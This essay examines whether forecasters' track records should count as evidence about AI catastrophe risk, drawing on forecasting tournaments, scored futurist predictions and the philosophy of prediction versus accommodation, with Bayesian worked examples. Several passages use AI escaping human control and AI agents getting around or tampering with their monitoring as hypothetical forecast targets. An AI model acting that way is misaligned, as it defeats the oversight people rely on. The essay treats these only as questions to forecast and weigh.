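Training runs and next year's test scores have many causes in common, so someone who was right about the first is worth listening to about the second. Hinton went outside his expertise when he moved from predicting what neural networks could learn to predicting the future of radiologists.

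The last two questions matter most for catastrophe, and almost nobody has a record on them. Forecasts of small failures would come closest to linking these questions to ones where forecasters do have a record, much as a range of magnification shared by two microscopes lets one be checked against the other. For example, a forecaster could predict how many times a company's AI agents will get around its monitoring next year, and how long the company will take to notice.

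### The Good Judgment Project

Some forecasting skill does carry over from one question to another. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers on 199 questions from the first two years. The agency chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. Volunteers could pick which ones to answer, and some might have picked easier ones, so the researchers compared each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question.

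Each person's accuracy was very consistent across questions, which would not be expected if accuracy were a matter of luck. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.88. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted about 15 questions each. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' accuracy still differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. People who did well on one region of the world also tended to do well on others.

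AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. Someone two standard deviations above average in one year should therefore be about 1.3 standard deviations above average the next. About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept that status the following year.

Accuracy carried over a lot, but between questions that were much alike. They concerned politics and economics, and stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. The superforecasters' continued accuracy may also be partly due to their circumstances. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years, when one would expect some of them to fall back towards the average. But the project had put them together in elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues found that working in a team correlated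 more strongly with accuracy (0.30) than either intelligence or political knowledge did (0.22 each).

A forecaster's intelligence helps her on any subject, but her knowledge of politics is less useful for judging what an AI system has learned. Nobody knows how strongly accuracy on political questions correlates with accuracy about AI catastrophe. If the correlation were 0.2, people two standard deviations above average on politics would, on average, be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average on catastrophe. Kokotajlo, who wrote AI Impacts' summary of the Good Judgment Project, warned that its results might not extend to technological progress or to events further in the future. He also noted that its forecasting advice isn't obviously specific to politics.

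### Forecasts over decades

A forecaster can also go beyond her tested record by predicting further ahead than anyone has checked. In 1988, Tetlock asked professionals about events up to five years away, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

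Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on border changes, where specialists had no short-range advantage. A short-range advantage was therefore some guide to long-range accuracy, at least within one subject. But the researchers chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a fair chance, so the result may not apply to AI, which has been changing very quickly.

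Writers have also scored much older technology forecasts, and they disagree about how accurate these were. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an assessment that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb Research of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they were famous for their science fiction rather than for having been right, which avoids the selection problem that Denrell and Fang describe. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions, most of which were about events at least 30 years ahead.

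Karnofsky gives results for all predictions and for those about technology alone. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture. The table leaves out predictions that were ambiguous or near misses.

| Writer | Right about technology | Right about its effects on the economy or culture | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
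| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |

All three did worse on technology's effects than on technology itself. Asimov was well ahead of Clarke on technology and slightly behind him on its effects, though 15 predictions are too few to conclude much from. In 1964 Asimov foresaw that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books, but he also thought that by 2014 vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

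Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people who were not trying very hard. He thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours weighing arguments and have practised giving accurate probabilities.

Dan Luu, who took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, came to a much harsher conclusion. By his count, Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. The people he found accurate, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their own field deeply. Luu admits he picked them from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right. Steve Ballmer and others who led Microsoft a decade later were just as well informed, yet Ballmer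 saw "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

Luu also accuses Karnofsky of inflating the scores by leaving out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. If we count everything in that category as a miss, including the ambiguous predictions, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu also objects that the scorers gave credit for statements that nothing could refute, such as that computers "may well" foster creativity. Still, he accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists he evaluated.

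Luu thinks today's forecasts add probabilities to guesses without improving them. In one model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how fast computing gets cheaper, and the people who estimated that rate were not experts on chips. This is a good reason to distrust the model's precision. But its median date for transformative AI was around 2055, and AI has advanced so much since 2022 that this looks, if anything, too late.

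Karnofsky and Luu disagree more about how to score predictions than about what kind of accuracy carries over to other questions. Luu finds that people forecast well on subjects they know in detail, largely as Magnus would expect. Karnofsky's figures suggest that even a writer who predicts technology well can predict its effects on society poorly. The theory that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on both kinds of prediction.

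### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set out to test, among other things, whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the risk of extinction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that 169 people took part between June and October. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and finally let everyone see what other groups had written. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way.

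The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more.

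By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI, and both groups had expected much less progress than there was. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
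| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But anyone who expected slow progress in general would have missed all four, so the true factor may be closer to 3 or 4. On the Olympiad, the experts were about as far off as Christiano, and the superforecasters were much further off than Christiano or Yudkowsky.

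The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts again had the larger error. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Being right about AI was therefore not, by itself, a reason to trust someone's forecast about hydrogen.

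Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow trends, which continued. Such questions do little to distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones.

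Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, which is the most important result for track-record arguments. Knowing that a participant was in the most accurate quarter would tell a reader little about whether that person's estimate of AI risk was above or below average. Giving the accurate participants more weight would therefore do little to settle the dispute.

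The lack of a correlation between short-term accuracy and risk estimates doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. Nearly everyone in the tournament was a good forecaster, and 38 questions, many of them easy, give only a rough measure of who was better, so a real connection could have gone undetected. The more accurate participants might also have given sounder risk estimates that clustered in the middle, which would not produce a correlation. The institute concludes only that short-term accuracy is so far limited evidence about whose risk estimates are most credible.

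The superforecasters' misses on AI bear on one part of their estimate, the chance that powerful AI will arrive at all. Suppose a superforecaster got her 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a chance of just under 1% if it does. If she becomes certain that powerful AI will arrive, her estimate rises to 0.95%, still well below the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap must come from what she expects powerful AI to do, which none of the four AI questions tested. Becoming certain of its arrival would raise her estimate to 3% only if she had originally given it a chance of at most about 13%.

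In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The "concerned" group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. This fits Barnes's idea that background beliefs lie behind an endorsement, but it also means a few results about AI may not change either side's views much.

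### Whether anyone can measure skill at forecasting catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who is good at estimating the risk of extinction from AI. They ask us to imagine that someone who has forecast elections very accurately announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe her, because alien landings are too unlike elections for her skill to carry over. They think extinction from AI is just as unlike anything people have successfully forecast.

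Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scores hardly penalize a forecaster for overestimating rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. With the log score it would take fewer, but still at least a hundred million.

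These huge numbers come largely from giving F and G different events, so that luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of those concern such rare events. That total is still more than any public forecaster has published, but an insurer or a weather service could produce that many.

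The gap between the tournament's two groups would be even easier to test. If the experts gave a 3% chance to each of a hundred separate risks and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, the chance of at least one disaster would be 95% by the experts' estimate and 32% by the superforecasters'. The outcomes would therefore be good evidence about which group was right. But nobody has a hundred cases that resemble human extinction from AI, and no scoring method can make up for that.

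Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. The small impacts serve the same purpose as Magnus's weak microscope. The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to look for something similar in AI. Tetlock suggests Bayesian question clustering, which AI Impacts describes as replacing a question too distant or vague to score with several precise ones that bear on it. Someone who expects AI to escape human control should expect certain things to happen first, and someone who thinks AI is easy to control should consider them less likely. If the two give different probabilities for those events, the outcomes will be evidence in favor of one of them, even though neither can ever have a record on extinction itself.

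This helps a lot if a theory predicts growing trouble as AI improves, but hardly at all if, like Yudkowsky's, it predicts that life will look much as usual until shortly before the end.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that risk estimates are too high. They think a forecaster who is unsure should choose a figure towards the top of her range, because the log score penalizes people so heavily for ruling out rare disasters. But the score is proper, so if she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, she does best to report the average, about 2.6%. In any case, the tournament rewarded people on its long-range questions for predicting each other's forecasts, since nobody could settle a question about extinction. Their main argument, that success at forecasting elections can't show that someone's estimate of the risk is right, applies as much to an estimate of one in a million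 as to one of 10%.

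## Whether the record still counts once the theory can be examined

A reader who cannot judge a theory may have little besides its author's record to go on. A reader who has studied the theory and its evidence could ignore the record, and many philosophers think she should. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers made much of them. The physicist Yuval Ne'eman took a similar view of a theory he had helped to develop, the "eightfold way", which had correctly predicted a new particle. In a passage Syrjänen quotes, Ne'eman says that "human nature stands in great awe when a prophecy comes true", but that the theory would have been just as effective if somebody had found the particle first.

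### Prior probabilities instead of dates

Keynes argued that a theorist's prior grounds matter, not the date of the prediction. This argument is strongest for a reader who can inspect those grounds. Barnes calls it the "Keynesian dissolution" of the paradox of predictivism.

Colin Howson agreed with Keynes and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, restated the point as a comparison of prior probabilities. Suppose a reader gives each of two rival theories of house prices a 20% chance of being true. One theory, $h'$, entails that prices will fall by 5% this year. The other, $h$, contains a free parameter, a number that the theory itself doesn't settle. It could take any of ten equally likely values, and only one of them yields a fall of 5%. When prices do fall by 5%, the supporters of $h$ choose that value and get a specific version of their theory, $h_a$, which fits the fall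 perfectly. But $h_a$ was only one of ten versions, so its prior probability was 2%. Call the fall $e$. Both $h'$ and $h_a$ entail it, so it leaves the ratio between them where it was:

$$\frac{P(h' \mid e)}{P(h_a \mid e)} = \frac{P(h')}{P(h_a)} = \frac{0.20}{0.02} = 10$$

If all the other theories together gave the fall a 10% chance, the probability of $h'$ is now 71% and that of $h_a$ is 7%. The theory that predicted the fall is much more probable than the one that accommodated it, as a predictivist would expect. But the calculation would be the same if somebody had thought of $h'$ only after prices fell.

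The same reasoning applies to a theory that AI will escape human control at some unspecified date. Suppose a reader gives this theory a 20% chance, spread evenly over the next twenty years. If nothing happens in the first five years, her confidence should fall to about 16%, even if the theory's supporters never promised an early date. The versions with later dates still fit the evidence perfectly, but they had only three quarters of the theory's original probability. She can work this out without knowing anything about the supporters' other forecasts.

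Howson's argument works for a reader who can count the free parameters and assign the prior probabilities herself, but it doesn't show that prediction is useless to someone who can't. The encyclopedia points out that he and Keynes wrote before philosophers distinguished weak from strong predictivism, so it is unclear whether either would have rejected the weak view.

### Inspecting the theory directly

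Later critics often accept that successful prediction can be a sign of a theory's merits, but think the sign is unnecessary when scientists can see those merits directly. Collins (1994), in *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, denies that prediction has any value of its own, but concedes that knowing a theory predicted its data can reveal "something about the structural/relational features of a theory". Harker (2008), in *On the Predilections for Predictions*, argues that prediction has an extremely limited role in confirming theories. According to Douglas and Magnus, he regards it as a fallible sign that a theory explains a lot, and as superfluous where scientists can judge the explanation directly. He also asks why prediction should get more attention than other signs, such as long-lasting support or the backing of reputable scientists.

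Syrjänen replies that Harker hasn't shown that a preference for simple and powerful explanations accounts for every advantage predictivists have claimed. This seems fair, but predictivists share the burden of proof, since few of them have compared prediction with simplicity and explanatory power.

John Worrall has given the most detailed account of what a reader should inspect. He thinks that support depends on how a theory is related to the evidence, regardless of who thought of the theory or when. His slogan is "same evidence, same theory, same confirmation". If scientists need a piece of evidence to fix a free parameter in a theory, that evidence supports the resulting version of the theory only if they already have other reasons to believe the general theory. If the evidence follows from the theory without that adjustment, it supports the general theory as well.

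For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Scientists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern is then no reason to believe that light is a wave, although it shows which wavelength to use if it is. With that wavelength, scientists can use the theory to predict the pattern the light will make after passing through a single slit. If the prediction is right, it supports the wave theory itself.

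Worrall contrasts this with Philip Gosse, who believed that God had created the earth recently and explained fossils by saying that God had created them along with it. Gosse's theory can fit any fossil this way, so no fossil supports it. A reader can see this from the theory itself, without knowing when Gosse came up with his explanation.

Fresnel's judges seem to have examined his theory much as Worrall recommends. In their long report, they gave only two sentences to the bright spot that Poisson had thought absurd. They were more interested in how well Fresnel accounted for already known patterns, which he could calculate very precisely once he had measured the wavelength.

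Worrall's rule has difficulties with simpler cases. Howson imagines an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, the hypothesis that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black is very well supported, even though it was read off the draws. Worrall answers that we are taking for granted a general theory of how random draws work, and that the draws only fix its parameter. Syrjänen and several other philosophers find this unconvincing. Deborah Mayo offers a better test for such cases, which is whether the hypothesis would be very unlikely to fit the data if it were false. A hypothesis built from the data may pass this test, even though it will fit the data whatever they turn out to be. The urn hypothesis passes because it would probably not have matched the draws if it were false, whereas Gosse's theory would have matched the fossils whether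 or not it was true.

Ioannis Votsis objects that history can still affect support on Worrall's account. If two similar sets of data could each fix the same parameter, whichever one the theorist uses counts as accommodated and the other as predicted. Worrall replies that the theory gets one unit of full support either way. That answers most of the worry for a reader who has both sets, because the total support is the same whichever came first.

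Douglas and Magnus make the more practical objection that many theories have no clear mathematical structure, so nobody can count their free parameters. This is true of theories about what a superintelligent AI would want. An essay may depend on a dozen judgments about which analogies to take seriously, and its author could have adjusted any of them without readers noticing.

### Screening off

The dispute depends partly on how well a reader can inspect a theory. Suppose 100 analysts drew curves of house prices before the data came in, and their curves fitted the data. Another 100 fitted curves to the data afterwards. Of the curves drawn in advance, 80 are simple and 20 overfit the data. Of those drawn afterwards, 40 are simple and 60 overfit. A simple curve has a 90% chance of forecasting next year's prices well, and an overfitted one has a 20% chance, whichever group drew it.

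Someone who knows only that a curve came first should give it a 76% chance of doing well next year, against 48% for a curve that came afterwards. If she can then see that the curve is simple, the chance is 90% in both cases. Write $G$ for a good forecast next year, $S$ for a simple curve and $D$ for a curve that somebody drew in advance. Then

$$P(G \mid S, D) = P(G \mid S)$$

Once she knows that the curve is simple, its date no longer changes the probability of a good forecast. The date still matters if she might be wrong about whether the curve is simple. Suppose she correctly identifies 80% of simple curves and 80% of overfitted ones.

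| What the reader knows | Chance of a good forecast, curve drawn in advance | Chance of a good forecast, curve drawn afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the date | 76% | 48% | 28 points |
| The curve looks simple to her, and such judgments are right 80% of the time | 86% | 71% | 15 points |
| The curve is certainly simple | 90% | 90% | None |

An inspection that is right four times out of five is quite good, yet it removes only about half of the advantage. Hitchcock and Sober suggest using a more formal test, the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a family of curves by

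$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, so three extra parameters are worth having only if they raise the first term by more than three. They think anyone who can compute it can use it in place of the date.

Douglas and Magnus reply that the test depends on judgments it cannot check. Someone could take a very complicated curve, fix all but one of its coefficients, and present it as having a single parameter. Whether the fixed values are legitimate depends on background knowledge, and no formal rule settles it. Successful predictions give some assurance that scientists have made such choices well. Similarly, when chemists discovered argon, they had to add a column to the periodic table, and it was hard to say whether this made the table less simple. The new column soon led to successful predictions of neon and other gases,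 which settled the matter better than an argument about simplicity would have.

But examining a theory can also reveal weaknesses that its good record doesn't show. Bode's Law, a formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits, correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the position of the asteroid belt. Anyone who examined the formula could see that it gave no reason for the planets to be spaced that way. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune far from where the formula put it. A reader who had discounted the two successes because the formula lacked an explanation would have been right.

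Swinburne takes a middle position in *Predictivism*. He thinks the date of a hypothesis is normally irrelevant, but matters in unusual cases where the background evidence has a special character. A reader who knows that an expert predicted something, but can't find out why, may well be in such a case.

### White's argument from imperfect self-knowledge

Roger White goes further and argues that prediction keeps an advantage even for someone who thoroughly knows the theory and all the evidence for it. If he is right, no amount of study would make a predictor's record worthless.

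White first notes that to judge how strongly her evidence supports the theory, such a person relies on principles, such as how much to favor simple explanations or how far to trust an analogy. She also relies on facts about causes, including how accurate her instruments are and how well her senses work. She can use all of these without knowing exactly how reliable they are, so White says they are not fully transparent to her.

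Suppose theorists who rely on the same principles and instruments as she does select a theory without designing it to fit some fact, and the theory turns out to predict that fact. As White's archer illustrates, this is some evidence that the theorists were reliably aimed at the truth. She therefore has more reason to trust the principles and her own judgment of how well the evidence supports the theory.

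An experienced valuer is in much the same position. She may know every recorded fact about a house and still be unable to say exactly how she arrives at her price. If the last twenty houses she valued sold for about what she expected, she should trust today's figure more, although she has learned nothing new about the house. A colleague who has seen the same house should trust it more too.

This argument avoids Dellsén's objection about the mysterious weight of a theory's origin. White holds that the origin doesn't matter in itself, and that a prediction's success is further evidence about how well people weigh evidence. Critics can accept this and still say that he has defended a weaker claim than that prediction is intrinsically better. Douglas and Magnus think it is a mistake to imagine a perfectly informed judge at all, because real scientists never know their theories perfectly or see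 all the logical consequences.

White's argument is convincing, but the person who made the prediction doesn't get all the credit. If the valuer learned her methods at a large firm, her successes are evidence for the firm's methods, and so for the valuations of everyone there. They favor her in particular only if they reflect something her colleagues may lack, such as more care or better judgment. If a colleague values the same house differently, we can't tell from their shared methods which of them is right.

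When forecasters were right about AI because they trusted straight-line trends, their success is mostly a reason to trust such trends. An optimist who extends the same trends deserves as much of this credit as Kokotajlo does.

A well-informed reader also learns less from another success when people have already tested the principles behind it many times. Chemists have relied on their scales so often that one more accurate prediction adds almost nothing to their trust in the scales. But hardly anyone has tested whether analogies with evolution, or theorems about ideal agents, are a good guide to advanced AI. A record of success with those principles would therefore be very valuable, but forecasts of computing power and revenue don't provide one.

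### Whether accommodation is really more dangerous

White treats prediction as a positive sign. Other arguments for preferring prediction rest on the dangers of accommodation. Syrjänen agrees that overfitting, searching data for chance patterns, and fudging are real problems, but he thinks that philosophers have neglected the problems of prediction and that the evidence does not yet justify the preference.

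A scientist who announces a hypothesis in advance can still measure the result in several ways and report the one that suits her best. Murphy and Aguinis simulated this cherry-picking and compared it with searching the data for a hypothesis afterwards. The true effect size was 0.20. With samples of 100, ten results to choose from, and 40% of researchers doing so, cherry-picking raised the estimate to 0.258 and searching afterwards raised it to 0.264. The difference became large only under extreme assumptions. When 80% of researchers misbehaved and could search the results of a whole field for a hypothesis, cherry-picking raised the estimate to 0.316 and searching afterwards raised it to 0.417.

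Journals also tend to publish surprising predictions that succeed, while failed ones often go unpublished. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies from important journals, the surprising results were among the least likely to replicate. On fudging, Syrjänen cites journal editors and researchers who say they can usually recognise a contorted theory by reading it, even without knowing how its author arrived at it. Their testimony is weaker evidence, because an editor wouldn't know about the fudged theories she failed to notice.

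He allows one clear exception, for models that are too complicated for anyone to inspect. Climate models contain parameters for processes that are too small or poorly understood to represent directly, and scientists tune these to past data. A tuned model may fit the past because it represents the climate well or because several of its errors cancel out, and often nobody can tell which. Success with data that the scientists didn't use for tuning is better evidence that the model represents the climate well, but the evidence is modest, since nobody knows how the parameters will behave at much higher levels of carbon dioxide. Dellsén points out that tuning to data that were already available has an advantage, because even committed sceptics can't reasonably claim that somebody faked the data to suit the model.

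Most of this doesn't affect the agent-based accounts of Maher, White and Barnes. They require only that accommodation be less informative about the theorist than prediction, not that it be careless or dishonest. Cherry-picking is also less of a worry when someone else grades a public forecaster's predictions.

Syrjänen has a separate argument that does affect these accounts. Many scientists compete over long periods to make successful predictions, and the community remembers those who succeed. Some will succeed without a reliable method, so a success need not be evidence of one. The same problem arises with flawless records in a crowd of guessers, and the remedy is again to count attempts as well as successes.

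### Three readers of the arguments about AI risk

The main arguments about AI risk are public but hard to assess, so their authors' records can still be useful evidence. The "concerned" and "skeptical" groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study gave such different estimates of the risk that at least one group must have misjudged the arguments. How much weight a forecaster's record deserves depends on whether the reader can assess the arguments better than those groups did.

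If an engineer who trains AI systems can judge whether a particular argument about training is sound, then once she has examined it, she can learn little more about it from the author's record. If he claims that a training method tends to produce some unintended goal, she can look for errors in the reasoning or run an experiment, and it hardly matters whether he was right about chip sales. White's argument still gives her some reason to care about successes that came from the same kind of reasoning, but anyone else's successes with that reasoning would count equally. She may also be unable to judge other parts of the theory, such as how governments would respond to a dangerous system, and there she is in the same position as everyone else.

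A reader who can't assess the arguments at all has no better evidence to use in place of the record, so she should give it whatever weight is appropriate for the question she cares about. For AI risk, a good record can change her view a fair amount on how soon AI will be able to do something, and very little on whether it will turn against people. She can also ask someone like the engineer about particular steps, because an expert's direct examination of a step is usually better evidence about it than another person's success on a different subject.

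The reader most likely to go wrong is one who thinks she can judge the arguments but can't. Suppose she inspects the curves of house prices and is right no more often than a coin toss, but trusts her judgment completely. When a curve looks simple to her, she gives it a 90% chance of forecasting well. Her inspection tells her nothing, so the true chance is still 76% if somebody drew the curve in advance and 48% if not. She has ignored when the curve was drawn, which was her only useful evidence, and would have done better not to look at the curves.

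She can get some idea of which kind of reader she is by checking how her judgment has done on arguments about AI that events have since tested. Rereading the current arguments can't tell her, because she would be relying on the same judgment as before. If, for example, she was completely convinced by Marcus's 2022 argument that deep learning was hitting a wall, she should work out what misled her before relying on her opinion of his newer arguments, or of Yudkowsky's. If she never recorded what she thought at the time, she can start now by writing down probabilities for what the current arguments imply about the next year or two.

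## Calculating how much credit reaches the theory

A reader who relies on a forecaster's record can calculate how much a successful prediction should raise her confidence in the forecaster's theory if she puts numbers on her assumptions. Suppose a forecaster endorses the theory that advanced AI will escape human control, and has just correctly forecast AI's scores on a mathematics test. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured anything like them for a real forecaster.

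Before the test, the reader gives him a 30% chance of being reliable. If he is reliable, she thinks his theory has a 60% chance of being true. If he isn't, she gives it a 10% chance, the same as if nobody had endorsed it. She therefore starts by giving the theory a 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%, chance of being true. She also thinks a reliable forecaster had an 80% chance of getting the test scores right, and an unreliable one a 40% chance.

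The likelihood ratio is 2, so his success raises the odds that he is reliable from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%. The 60% and the 10% stay as they were, because the test scores tell her nothing about the theory except through him. The new probability of the theory is

$$0.46 \times 0.6 + 0.54 \times 0.1 = 0.33$$

Further successes have less and less effect, even if they are all independent:

| Successes | Probability that he is reliable | Probability of his theory |
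|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 46% | 33% |
| 2 | 63% | 42% |
| 5 | 93% | 57% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 59.9% |

Evidence of his reliability can never raise the theory's probability above 60%, because that is the probability she would give it if she were certain he was reliable. The first success adds eight percentage points and the sixth adds less than two. If she had started by giving him a 10% chance of being reliable, he would have needed more successes to bring the theory close to 60%, but the limit would have been the same. To raise the limit, she would need evidence that reliable forecasters are right about theories of this kind more than 60% of the time.

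The reader uses the forecaster much as an archaeologist uses a dating technique. Before trusting it on an undated object, the archaeologist can try it on objects inscribed with their dates. Bovens and Hartmann model this kind of check in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In one of their examples, a favorable report from an untested instrument raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. If the instrument had first got two known dates right, their formula would give 70%. It would never give more than 75%, because even a report known to be true would leave the hypothesis uncertain in this example.

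They assume that the objects in the check vary, for instance in site and style. Five forecasts that AI will keep improving are more like five pots from the same site, so they might leave the theory close to 33%.

Bovens and Hartmann also find that a second favorable report from a dubious instrument can make a hypothesis less probable if unreliable instruments nearly always give favorable reports and what they report would be rare even if the hypothesis were true. Similarly, when a commentator calls every new AI model a breakthrough, the second announcement may mostly show that he says this about all of them.

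### Why credit shrinks along the way

The successful prediction doubled the odds that the forecaster is reliable but multiplied the odds on his theory by only about 1.5. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji prove that this kind of difference doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose some evidence supports one claim, which in turn supports another, and none of them entails the next. If the evidence bears on the second claim only through the first, it supports the second less strongly than it supports the first. This holds for all thirteen of the main measures of support that philosophers use. For example, Smith's testimony that a miracle occurred is weaker evidence that God exists than that the miracle occurred. If we have only Jones's word that Smith said so, the evidence is weaker still.

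The theorem doesn't specify how much support is lost, but one of the thirteen measures makes this easy to calculate. This measure is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and the shares for each link in the chain can be multiplied. The success removed 16 of the 70 points of doubt about the forecaster, or 23%. Learning for certain that he was reliable would remove 35 of the 75 points of doubt about the theory, or 47%. Multiplying the two gives 11%, which is the eight points out of 75 that the theory gained.

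One weak step is therefore enough to make the whole argument weak. Suppose that reliability about test scores carries over poorly to questions about control, so the reader gives the theory only a 30% chance if the predictor is reliable, instead of 60%. The theory then starts at 16%, one success raises it to 19%, and further successes can never raise it above 30%. If her own assessment of the theory screens off his reliability, the theory is equally probable whether or not he is reliable, and the success doesn't change its probability.

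A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* saw a similar loss in the Olympiad bet. People wanted to know whose model of AI was right, but the bet compared what Christiano and Yudkowsky each came up with after a few hours' thought.

### Direct support and double counting

A success can also support a theory directly. Suppose the theory that AI will escape human control implies that AI agents will probably tamper with their monitoring next year. The reader gives the tampering an 80% chance if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the tampering happens, the odds on the theory rise from 1:3 to 2:3, and its probability from 25% to 40%. She would reach the same figure if nobody had forecast the tampering. Enough independent successes of this kind could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 100%, and five would raise it from 25% to 91%.

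The success doubles the odds on the theory, bringing its probability to 40%, and this already includes the support that comes from the forecaster looking more reliable. On the reader's assumptions, the forecaster has a 72% chance of being reliable if his theory is true and only a 16% chance if it is false, so his forecasts are more likely to succeed if the theory is true. Her overall chances of a success, 80% if the theory is true and 40% if it is false, include this effect. Multiplying the odds by a further 1.5 or so because the forecaster now looks more reliable would count the same success twice and wrongly bring the theory to about 50%.

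When a success bears on both the person and the theory, the safest method is to list the four possible combinations and count each success once. Take a forecast that the theory entails, and imagine 1,000 cases that fit the reader's original assumptions:

| Forecaster | Theory | Cases | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 180 | 100% | 180 |
| Reliable | False | 120 | 50% | 60 |
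| Unreliable | True | 70 | 100% | 70 |
| Unreliable | False | 630 | 33% | 210 |

Of the 520 successes, 240 come from reliable forecasters, or 46%, as before. The theory is true in 250 of the 520, or 48%. A reader who calculated the 48% and then added credit for the forecaster's improved record would get 58%.

The theory is true in 180 of the 240 successes by reliable forecasters, or 75%, so the earlier ceiling no longer holds. The theorem doesn't apply either, as Roche and Shogenji recognise, because the evidence now supports the theory directly as well as through the forecaster.

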